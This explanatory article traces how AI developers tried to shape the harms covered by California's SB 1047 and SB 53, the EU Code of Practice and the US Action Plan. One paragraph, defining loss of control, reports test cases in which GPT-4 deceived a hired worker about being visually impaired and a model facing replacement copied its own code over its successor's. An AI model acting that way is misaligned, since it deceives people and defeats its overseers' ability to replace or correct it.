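# How AI developers tried to shape the scope of catastrophic risk rules, 2024–2026

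## Four processes and the submissions they received

Catastrophic risk rules for artificial intelligence are laws and codes of practice aimed at rare, very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid. Each rule must define the harms it covers, and the companies that build the most capable models have taken a close interest in the wording. Most of the public record of what they asked for comes from four processes: two California bills, SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025); the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025 after three drafts; and a White House request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan in early 2025. The five developers relevant here are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone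 to download; and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and builds some of its own.

### What the definition decides

SB 53, now law in California, defines a "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed behaviours. Most of the law's duties refer back to that term. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about that risk. It must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report certain incidents within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements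 about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who warn of one.

If legislators remove a harm from the definition, a developer can still test for it, but these duties no longer apply to it. The same committee's survey of frontier model dangers covers political propaganda, chatbots that shift people's opinions, and the displacement of workers, none of which the definition names.

SB 1047 attached much heavier consequences to its own term, "critical harm". The June 2024 version required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause a critical harm, and barred release if an unreasonable risk remained, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Requests to narrow the two definitions may look alike, but a phrase that adds some paragraphs of disclosure under SB 53 could have kept a product off the market under SB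 1047.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Because capability can't be measured in a single number, legislators use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the SB 1047 analysis, the most advanced models of mid-2024 were trained with roughly a tenth of that. *CBRN* refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

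*Loss of control* means that a model acts outside the control of its developer or user. In tests described in the committee's 2025 analysis, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with impaired vision so that he would solve an anti-bot puzzle for it, and a model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was to go. The committee also said that experts disagreed considerably about how serious the danger was, partly because there was still little evidence.

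*Systemic risk* is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses them. The International AI Safety Report, whose categories the California committee borrowed, instead uses "systemic risks" for things like labour market disruption, market concentration and copyright infringement, which can confuse anyone comparing the Californian and European documents.

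### SB 1047, the veto and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups that promoted the bill and worked on it with him: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Legislative committees rewrote parts of the bill, and anyone could send them written comments through their websites or attend a hearing. The bill passed both houses by the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It would have allowed the Attorney General to sue developers, with penalties tied to the cost of training the model.

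In his veto message, which the committee's 2025 analysis quotes at length, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and rejected the view that the state had no role. He objected to SB 1047's choice of models, because it covered only the largest and most expensive ones and he thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. In the quoted passages, he did not object to the bill's list of harms.

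He had said that the problem was real but that the solution was not sufficiently grounded in evidence, so he asked experts to supply the evidence. Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Wiener told legislators that the group included one of SB 1047's most vocal opponents, according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He gave no name, but Li had published an article against the bill in August 2024.

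The group issued its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener had by then been carrying SB 53 for months as a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He had said he would wait for the report, and once it was out he quickly wrote a set of its recommendations into the bill. At the hearing on 16 July, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained that the committee had got about a week to digest the material, and that the staff analysis ran to 53 pages.

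For scope, the most important idea SB 53 took from the working group's report was *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to those people already face. The working group advised policymakers to ask whether these models pose risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee presented SB 53's definition as applying that test. In its example, a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can pull the information together and guide the person through making one. The report also shaped the disclosure duties, the wider protection for whistleblowers, and the incident reporting system, which is mandatory for developers and optional for members of the public.

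SB 53 did not follow the report everywhere, though. The working group had stressed independent evaluation, but the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since a small firm can build a risky model. The final bill nonetheless reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and three trade associations quoted the report to the legislature on this point. Both sides could therefore cite the report as an authority, and its existence alone does not explain the wording of a given clause.

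Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement is mild compared with SB 1047's. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its own framework or to publish or report as required, and Wiener told the July hearing that the bill created no new liability for the harms themselves.

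### The European and federal processes

The EU Code supplements the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but it leaves open much of how they should do so and calls for a code of practice to supply the detail. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, appointed independent experts as chairs to write the code. Close to a thousand participants, including model providers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, could comment on the drafts and attend working group meetings. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

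Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. One that declines must still comply and has to demonstrate this in some other way. Providers that fail to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code's list of risks for signatories to assess is therefore a practical interpretation of binding law.

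The American process produced an AI Action Plan, which sets tasks for federal agencies but has no legal force over developers. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump told his advisers to prepare the plan, and on 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what it should include. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded by the 15 March deadline, and the government later published their comments. The administration released the plan on 23 July 2025.

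Commenters on the Action Plan had no draft to respond to, so they proposed priorities, whereas a lobbyist in California would have proposed edits. Their comments are still useful because companies were telling three governments, in the same few months, which dangers deserved official attention. The third EU draft came out four days before the American deadline, and the California working group was still working on its report.

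### What each developer submitted

The table lists the main submissions and public positions. "Support if amended" and "oppose unless amended" are standard labels in Sacramento for a position that depends on changes to the bill.

| Process | Who | Date | Position | Full text public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | 23 July 2024; 21 August 2024 | Support if amended; later told the Governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Yes |
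| SB 1047 | OpenAI | 21 August 2024 | Opposed; preferred federal rules | Yes |
| SB 1047 | Meta | June 2024 | Opposed | Press quotations |
| SB 1047 | Google, Microsoft | – | No registered position at the hearing of 18 June 2024 | – |
| SB 1047 | Trade association coalition | 8 May 2024 | Opposed | Yes, from SIIA |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | September 2025 | Support | Printed in the Assembly committee's analysis |
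| SB 53 | OpenAI | 12 August 2025 | Asked the Governor for deemed compliance; took no side on the bill | Yes |
| SB 53 | Google, Meta, Microsoft | – | No registered position at the hearing of 11 September 2025 | – |
| SB 53 | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | September 2025 | Oppose unless amended | In part, in the same analysis |
| EU Code | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | By August 2025 | Signed the final text | The AI Office did not publish comments on the drafts |
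| EU Code | Meta | 18 July 2025 | Refused to sign | As above |
| Action Plan | Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | Recommendations, with no draft to support or oppose | Yes |
| Action Plan | OpenAI, Google | 13 March 2025 | As above | Yes |
| Action Plan | Meta, Microsoft | March 2025 | As above | Yes |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic sent its July letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee that would decide whether SB 1047 reached the Assembly floor. OpenAI wanted "deemed compliance" from Governor Newsom, which means treating a developer that meets one regime's rules as having met another's.

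Meta's letter of June 2024 is the weakest entry, because its content comes from *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a news item that survives as a repost on an anonymous blog. According to that item, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they are not equipped to prevent and would discourage them from releasing models openly. Meta was clearly hostile to the bill, and one of its representatives told the Los Angeles Times that August that SB 1047 was a hard bill to "red line and fix". The remark also suggests why Meta left less to compare with the statute than Anthropic did, since Meta mostly wanted no bill and Anthropic was asking for a different one.

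The entries for Google and Microsoft are blank because neither company appears among the registered supporters and opponents in the two Assembly analyses. Both may have sent letters at other times or to other offices, so the blanks don't show indifference. Trade associations, meanwhile, spoke out often. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) posted the coalition letter it had signed against SB 1047 in May, which argued, among other things, that the issue should be handled at the federal level. Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, announced a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill and compared the bill to science fiction. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed both bills. Google and Meta are members of CCIA, and Microsoft belongs to BSA, a software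 association that wanted changes to SB 1047 and registered against SB 53.

### Who testified in Sacramento

At four of the main committee hearings on the two bills, no one who identified themselves as speaking for any of the five developers testified or stated a position at the microphone. The associations spoke instead, helped by a few sympathetic outsiders.

The CalMatters transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 2 April 2024 shows that the opposing witnesses came from CalChamber and Chamber of Progress. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) records CalChamber testifying on 18 June with a man from a small San Diego company that forecasts microclimates for farmers, who conceded that the bill would not cover his own model. On 2 July, CalMatters records CalChamber testifying before the Assembly Judiciary Committee with Ion Stoica,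 a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz sent someone to register its opposition that day, so the format did not keep companies away. At the SB 53 hearing on 16 July 2025, the opposing witnesses came from CalChamber and TechNet.

These were not the only hearings. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, for example, had heard SB 53 the previous evening. The hearings were also a poor venue for arguing over definitions. At both Assembly privacy committee hearings, each side had two witnesses with two minutes apiece, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. The plainest request about scope came in July 2025, when, according to CalMatters, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber asked legislators to simplify and narrow the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capabilities, but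 offered no replacement wording.

### What the record leaves out

Much of the negotiation took place in private. Wiener told the July 2025 hearing that his office was seeking input from large companies and had been "incessantly pestering" industry for proposals. No public minutes exist of the responses. The Governor also took part in the drafting. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a statement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, Wiener thanked him for working with the authors to refine the legislation. KQED reported that critics of SB 1047 had also rallied three Bay Area members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, to help stop that bill in 2024. A published letter may therefore repeat a request that a company had already made by telephone, or one that someone else had made first.

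The gap is wider for the EU Code. The drafts and signatures are public, but the AI Office did not release the comments made in between. Readers can often see that a risk moved from one list to another, but they have to infer who wanted the change, using press statements, open letters and whatever the participants chose to disclose.

Association letters raise a different difficulty because they give the agreed position of many members and leave out their disagreements. Daylami told the July hearing that some of CalChamber's members had flagged concerns about the latest amendments, but did not say which. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a dozen ways SB 53 had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", several of them about scope, and attributed none to a particular company or association. The list is good evidence that industry opposition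 as a whole changed the text, but neither it nor the letters show whether Google or Microsoft cared about a given exemption.

The surviving documents are also a biased sample, because the companies largely chose what to publish about the California bills and the EU Code. Anthropic's letters are public, specific and mostly constructive, so its requests are the easiest of the five companies' to compare with changes in a text. A company that worked through CalChamber and a few phone calls could have had as much effect while leaving almost no requests of its own to compare.

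## How to judge whether a submission changed a text

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked California legislators to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from SB 1047's definition of critical harm. They passed the bill without that exclusion, but put a similar one into SB 53, which became law in 2025. Anthropic may have got its way in the end. To conclude that it did, a reader has to judge both whether the text came to match the request and whether the request is the reason it did.

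### Which requests are about scope

Suppose a draft law covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, provided they cause more than 100 deaths. A developer that wants to change the range of harms can ask the drafters to do any of the following:

- Add a category, such as mass manipulation of public opinion.
- Remove a category, for instance by striking out loss of control.
- Narrow a category's definition, so that "cyberattack" means only an attack on a power grid or something equally vital. Raising the harm threshold has the same sort of effect.
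- Add an exclusion, which leaves the list alone but takes certain cases out of it, such as a government's own cyberattacks.
- Make a category optional, so that developers may assess it but needn't.
- Hand the decision to another authority, such as a federal agency, which would then decide which harms count.

Adding a category widens the rule. The other requests usually narrow it, although a new authority could be stricter than the old one.

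Some requests fit two of these descriptions. Anthropic wanted an exclusion for military operations, on the grounds that the federal government, which is responsible for defence and foreign policy, was a better forum than a state for debating them. That is also a reason for handing the decision to the federal government. The simplest way to classify such a request is by what the drafters would have had to write, which in this case was an exclusion.

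Requests about enforcement, penalties or which companies a rule covers are separate from requests about which harms it covers, even when they would weaken the rule more. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That freed some companies from the heavier duties for every harm on the bill's list, but it didn't change which harms were listed.

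Requests about scope can be hard to tell apart from requests about enforcement. SB 1047 protected employees who warned the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to protect only warnings about false statements and breaches of a company's own safety plan. The definition of critical harm would have stayed the same, but less would have depended on it. If that were enough to make a request about scope, almost any change to a bill could qualify, so this one belongs with enforcement.

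### Four possible outcomes

A request counts as accepted if the final text does what the company asked, even if the wording differs. It counts as partly accepted if the text makes only some of the change or a weaker version of it, and as refused if the text lacks it. A refusal doesn't show motive, since the drafters may have considered the request carefully or not at all. A request counts as "accepted later" if it failed in one text and succeeded in a later one, as can happen when a legislature returns to a subject after a veto.

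Assigning any of these labels requires comparing the right versions of a text. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between its introduction and the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed. When Anthropic sent its letter on 23 July, the current version was that of 3 July, so only the changes made on 19 and 22 August could have been made in response.

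The label "accepted later" is easy to overuse. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic asked legislators to delete that section in 2024, but they kept it. The committee's summary of SB 53 contains no such duty. However, SB 53 was a new and much smaller bill, and its drafters may not have wanted to regulate cloud providers. The label fits better where drafters added something a company had wanted or deleted from a draft something it had objected to.

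### From a match to a cause

A request was accepted if the text matches it, but it influenced the text only if the drafters would have written something else without it. Nobody can rerun the drafting to check, so claims of influence rely on indirect evidence, and some kinds are much better than others.

The best evidence is a statement by the person who wrote the text. When the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with amendments on 15 August 2024, Wiener said of Anthropic, in a statement quoted by Pluribus News, "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments they proposed". He added that the company hadn't got everything it asked for. This is unusually direct evidence, but he didn't say which amendments he meant, and he also claimed to have met the core concerns of many others in the industry. He also had a reason to be generous, because the bill was heading for a floor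 vote and having a well-known AI company involved helped to answer the charge that the bill would wreck the industry.

Some of the bill's critics gave a similar account for the opposite reason. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI complained that the amendments served to "appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for academics and open-source developers. The claim that companies won changes is more credible when both the bill's author and one of its opponents believed it.

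Distinctive wording is the next best evidence. SB 1047 required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic asked for a clause making the quality of that protocol a factor in whether a developer had exercised "reasonable care". The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists the protocol's quality first among four considerations relevant to that question. "Reasonable care" is an old phrase from negligence law and would prove little on its own. The link to the protocol's quality is much more specific, and together with Wiener's statement it is strong evidence that the clause came from Anthropic. Shared wording can still mislead, for example if both sides copied from a third source, or if a company asked for language that a drafter had already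 shown it in private.

Timing is weaker evidence that a submission changed a text. Dates can rule influence out, since a change that came before a request can't have resulted from it, but they are poor evidence of influence because many groups lobby around the same deadlines. The committee adopted its amendments about three weeks after Anthropic's letter. But Meta had taken its objections to the Los Angeles Times' editorial board the week before the vote, and on the day of the vote eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom urging a veto if the bill passed. So Wiener would have had reason to soften the bill that August even if Anthropic had never written.

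A match between what a company wanted and what the text says is, by itself, the weakest evidence that its submission changed the text. Companies ask for many changes (Anthropic's letter alone lists fifteen), and some of what any developer wants will end up in a bill for other reasons.

A text may also change for other reasons. Other commenters may have made the same request, or experts may have recommended the change in a report. A bill's author also has to consider the governor's objections, because the governor can veto the bill. Drafters also borrow from earlier policy, including companies' own policies. Anthropic pointed out that SB 1047's safety protocols resembled plans that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntarily. A drafter who borrows from such a plan is using a company's ideas, even though the company may never have sent a letter.

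Even a drafter's own account needs checking against this list. In August 2024, when SB 1047 needed votes in the Assembly, Senator Scott Wiener credited an AI company. By September 2025 SB 53 had passed and needed only Newsom's signature, and Wiener's office presented the bill in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, as enacting the working group's recommendations. Both accounts may be accurate, but each was also what its audience would have most liked to hear. The Assembly privacy committee gave a more complicated account, in which SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report.

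### The military exclusion as a worked example

Anthropic listed the military exclusion among its "minor changes". It wanted the definition of critical harm to exclude military or intelligence operations "in line with the national security objectives of the United States". In the same item, it asked legislators to delete the catch-all clause, which covered other harms of comparable severity. It was concerned about liability for "authorized government use of force". If the armed forces used a model in an operation that killed many people, the developer might have had to defend itself in California under a law written mainly to address accidents and terrorism.

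The enrolled bill has three exclusions from critical harm, none of which concerns the military, intelligence agencies or any other part of government. The catch-all clause also remains.

The outcome for SB 1047 is a refusal, although another part of the bill lifted the developer's main duties to the extent that they "would strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. That provision gave Anthropic much less than half of what it wanted. A developer selling a model to the Pentagon would still have had to test it for critical harms and take reasonable care to prevent them, unless the contract ruled that out. The duties would also have applied in full to every use of the same model outside the contract. The definition of critical harm, which Anthropic had asked legislators to change, made no allowance for the operation itself. The enrolled text also doesn't show when the drafters added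 the contract provision, and if it was already in the July version, it can't have been a reply to Anthropic.

Anthropic's request counts as accepted later, in SB 53, though in different words and with a somewhat different scope. The bill's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes from "catastrophic risk" any foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This is broader than Anthropic's wording because it also covers civilian agencies, but narrower because the government must be acting lawfully. Anthropic's test was whether an operation served national security objectives, which an unlawful operation might do. Anthropic's wording could also arguably have covered an allied military pursuing American aims, which SB 53's does not. Both wordings give the same result in the ordinary case of a lawful operation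 by American forces.

It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic caused this. The best evidence is the Assembly privacy committee's list of concessions to the bill's opponents, which includes the exemption. The list is close to a drafter's own statement, so it makes pressure from opponents a better explanation than the working group's advice. But it names no company, and taken literally it points away from Anthropic, which by then supported the bill. Still, Anthropic could have asked for changes over the summer, before it came out in support in September.

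The other evidence is weak. The two phrases share no distinctive language, and more than a year separates them. Wiener had the chance to take the idea from Anthropic, which had sent him a copy of its 2024 letter. But Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion applied only weakly to SB 53, which created no new liability for the harms themselves. In that bill, the exclusion mostly spares developers from assessing and disclosing certain risks, so whoever wanted it in 2025 may have had a different reason.

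The Governor's veto is a weak rival explanation for the exclusion. Newsom defended a state role in regulating AI's "potential national security implications" in his veto message, which doesn't sound like a request for a federal exemption, although he may have said something else in private. Earlier policy is a better explanation, because the contract provision in SB 1047 shows that legislators were already wary of conflict with the federal government. States have little power to regulate federal activity, and a cautious legislative lawyer might have added the exclusion to avoid a constitutional fight, whether or not a company suggested it.

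The record supports the claim that industry opposition helped produce the exclusion, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's letter contributed. A letter from 2025 containing the phrase "lawful activity of the federal government", or a statement from Wiener about where he got the phrase, would help a lot in settling the question.

### What became of the rest of the letter

Anthropic's list had six main items and nine minor ones. Only one of the fifteen, about military operations and the catch-all clause, concerned which harms the bill covered. The company restated the existing threshold of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage and did not ask to change it.

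Most of the rest concerned enforcement. The July version of SB 1047 let the state sue over an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this was premature because researchers were still working out which precautions worked. Its own voluntary plan had taken months to draft, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product launch. Anthropic proposed instead that developers write and publish their protocols, that the state punish them for misrepresenting what they did, and that courts consider a protocol's quality if a catastrophe happened.

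This would still have left developers with substantial liability. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse. It concluded that a developer whose poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe should share the blame with anyone else responsible. The company committed to supporting the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, but left its position open if they made only some.

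| What Anthropic asked for | Enrolled SB 1047 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Main penalties need actual harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek court orders earlier | Partly accepted |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in "reasonable care" | Included | Accepted |
| Drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Dropped, with some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency | Partly accepted |
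| Delete rules on uniform pricing | Deleted | Accepted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Accepted |
| Treat a retrained model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a computing threshold in place of the percentage | Partly accepted |
| Delete customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Still covers warnings about critical harm | Refused |
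| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused, accepted later in SB 53 |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept | Refused, accepted later in SB 53 |

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company still disliked the mandatory audits because the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors. It also worried that the Attorney General might overreach by seeking court orders before any harm occurred. It listed the cloud checks, the reporting deadline and the whistleblower rules as other problems that legislators hadn't fixed. Legislators amended the bill again the next day, but all of these provisions are in the enrolled version.

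"Halfway" is a fair description of the list as a whole, but legislators moved a long way towards Anthropic on enforcement and not at all on scope. The company didn't seem to mind much. It had called the military exclusion and the catch-all clause minor in July, and it mentioned neither in August.

The two requests in the table that later succeeded are also evidence about the origin of the military exclusion. SB 53 had a 15-day reporting deadline by the summer of 2025, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the September version added a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life. Legislators then removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in the same round of changes that added the federal exclusion. Three matches with one old letter are less likely to be a coincidence than one, especially since Wiener carried both bills.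 But nearly any developer would have liked a longer deadline and fewer protected whistleblowers. The matches make it more plausible that Anthropic's requests carried over from one bill to the next, but they can't show which of the three clauses, if any, legislators wrote because of the company.

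## Closed and open lists of harms in the California bills

Legislators rewrote California's list of harms several times between February 2024 and September 2025, and the table compares four versions. Wiener's original bill is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the version both houses passed is the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The July 2025 wording of SB 53 comes from an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the signed wording comes from the committee's September analysis.

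| Category | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Creating or using one, with mass casualties | Same | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | Same |
| Cyberattack | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives "precise instructions" for | Conducting or assisting in any cyberattack | Any cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
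| Crimes by a model | Autonomous conduct that would break the Penal Code if a human did it | Conduct with "limited human oversight" that does harm and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, under the same condition as cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Not named | Not named | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same |
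| Catch-all clause | "Other threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | None | None |

Both bills also require a minimum amount of harm. SB 1047 mixed outcomes and causes in one list, while SB 53 separates them. Under SB 53, enough people must die or be seriously injured, or enough property must be lost, and the harm must result from one of the listed kinds of behaviour.

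Under SB 1047, it was enough for a model to "materially enable" someone to make or use a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties, whereas SB 53's weapons provision applies only if the model gives expert-level help. Teaching a terrorist some basic chemistry might have met the SB 1047 test if the lessons turned out to matter, but it wouldn't meet the test in SB 53.

The category for crimes changed the most. SB 1047 began with any violation of the Penal Code. By June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, drafters had narrowed this to serious or violent felonies, but the version that passed covered a wider set of crimes again. The final SB 53 lists four crimes, not including arson. Suppose a user told a model that controlled robots to burn down an empty warehouse district, then left it unsupervised. California classes arson as a serious felony, so the July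 wording would have covered the fire. The signed wording probably doesn't, because nobody died and the model did what its user wanted.

### The catch-all clause

The catch-all clause in SB 1047 covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" as severe as the named ones. It made the list open, because a court could find that a developer had a duty to guard against a harm the bill did not name. The clause was in the bill from the beginning, but it referred to "threats" when the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in April 2024. Drafters had changed this to "grave harms" by June.

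Legislators kept the clause in SB 1047 despite Anthropic's request to delete it. Anthropic's only objection to the clause itself was that it was "vague". SB 53 has no such clause in either the July 2025 text or the signed one, so its list of harms is closed.

There is a decent argument that a closed list makes developers' duties more predictable, because developers know which harms to look for. SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a procedure for testing whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether it had followed them. A company can test whether a model gives useful advice on growing anthrax. It is much harder to write a test for a harm that nobody has named, or for an auditor to decide whether that test was good enough.

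One reply is that SB 1047's duty was less open-ended than this suggests. The bill required reasonable care against unreasonable risks, so a developer that missed a danger no one could have foreseen would have had a good defence. The Senate Judiciary Committee also pointed out that Californians already have to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others. That rule doesn't list the injuries it covers, and businesses are able to operate under it.

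Courts apply the ordinary-care rule after someone gets hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have barred the release of some models before anyone was hurt. Vague wording does more damage when it can keep a product off the market. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items, which might have helped developers. But the drafters weakened that protection by comparing unnamed harms with the named ones by severity, not by kind.

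The argument for an open list is that nobody can predict all the dangers of a technology that doesn't exist yet. In June 2024 the Assembly privacy committee described SB 1047 as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A year later the committee warned that if sectors such as healthcare and finance relied on a few models, a flaw in one could cause failures throughout the sector. If a flawed model gave hospitals the wrong drug doses and hundreds of patients died, SB 1047's catch-all clause could have covered the deaths. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover them, because nobody would have made a weapon or attacked a network, the errors wouldn't ordinarily amount to murder or assault, and the model wouldn't have escaped anyone's control.

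Defenders of a closed list can answer that the patients' families could still sue under other laws, and that legislators can add a category once they see the need for one. SB 53 doesn't make adding one easy. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the harms the law covers.

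SB 53's loss of control category partly makes up for this. If a model evades control and does enough damage, the category covers that damage whatever its form. It wouldn't cover bad medical advice from a model that remains under control.

The stricter bill had the open list, which is a little odd. Legislators could have kept the catch-all clause in SB 53 with much less burden on developers, since that bill mainly requires them to publish and report information.

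Anthropic's complaint may have influenced SB 53, but the committee's account of the bill offers another explanation that would be sufficient by itself. The committee defended the list on the basis of marginal risk, arguing that each named capability had required expert-level knowledge before frontier models. Drafters can apply that test to bioweapons or hacking, but not to an open category that names no capability. The closed list was also in the text by 8 July, before the changes that the committee attributed to opposition concerns.

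### Whether the named harms were hypothetical

Some opponents of SB 1047 thought the named harms were no better founded than the unnamed ones. Chamber of Progress made this point with its comparison to science fiction. Meta's reported complaint about scenarios that developers can't prevent was instead about who can stop a harm, and it could apply even to harms that happen every day.

Representative Zoe Lofgren made a similar argument about hypothetical harms in letters on the bill. She wrote as a member of Congress, not on behalf of the industry, so her letters show that the objection had support outside the companies but aren't evidence of what any developer asked for.

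Among developers, Anthropic used the word "hypothetical" most clearly, calling catastrophes "still hypothetical" in its July 2024 letter. It wrote that most current systems couldn't do such harm, but that the trend suggested they would very likely be able to in the near future. Anthropic used this point to support its enforcement proposals. It thought these should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to prepare for risks they didn't believe in, but would do so at their own peril.

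Calling the harms hypothetical could therefore support either a veto or a different system of enforcement. Neither would have led drafters to keep the bill but remove biological weapons or cyberattacks from its list of harms. On the public record, the catch-all clause was the only part of the list that a developer asked legislators to remove.

Wiener mostly argued that the bill required little. He called it a commonsense measure that codified commitments the largest companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This was a good answer to the complaint that the bill was too burdensome. It was also awkward for the companies that had made the commitments, since they presumably thought the dangers were real. The commitments don't show that the harms were close, however, because a company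 may take precautions against something it considers very unlikely.

The Assembly privacy committee made a similar argument in June 2024. It opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that loss of control could end in human extinction and said that the companies had acknowledged the risks. The committee noted that developers already claimed to carry out much the same risk assessments as SB 1047 required. The bill would forbid the use of a model only in extreme cases, and the committee called this "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. This argument required only that the harms be severe enough to justify some modest preparation, even if they were unlikely.

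After Newsom's veto, that was no longer enough, because he had asked for rules better grounded in evidence. In July 2025 the committee quoted the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may spend effort on measures that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for stronger evidence may act too late. In a concession to the critics, the committee also listed bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and displaced workers among the harms that had already occurred, and called loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors "less-established". Neither bill named any of the harms that the committee said had already occurred.

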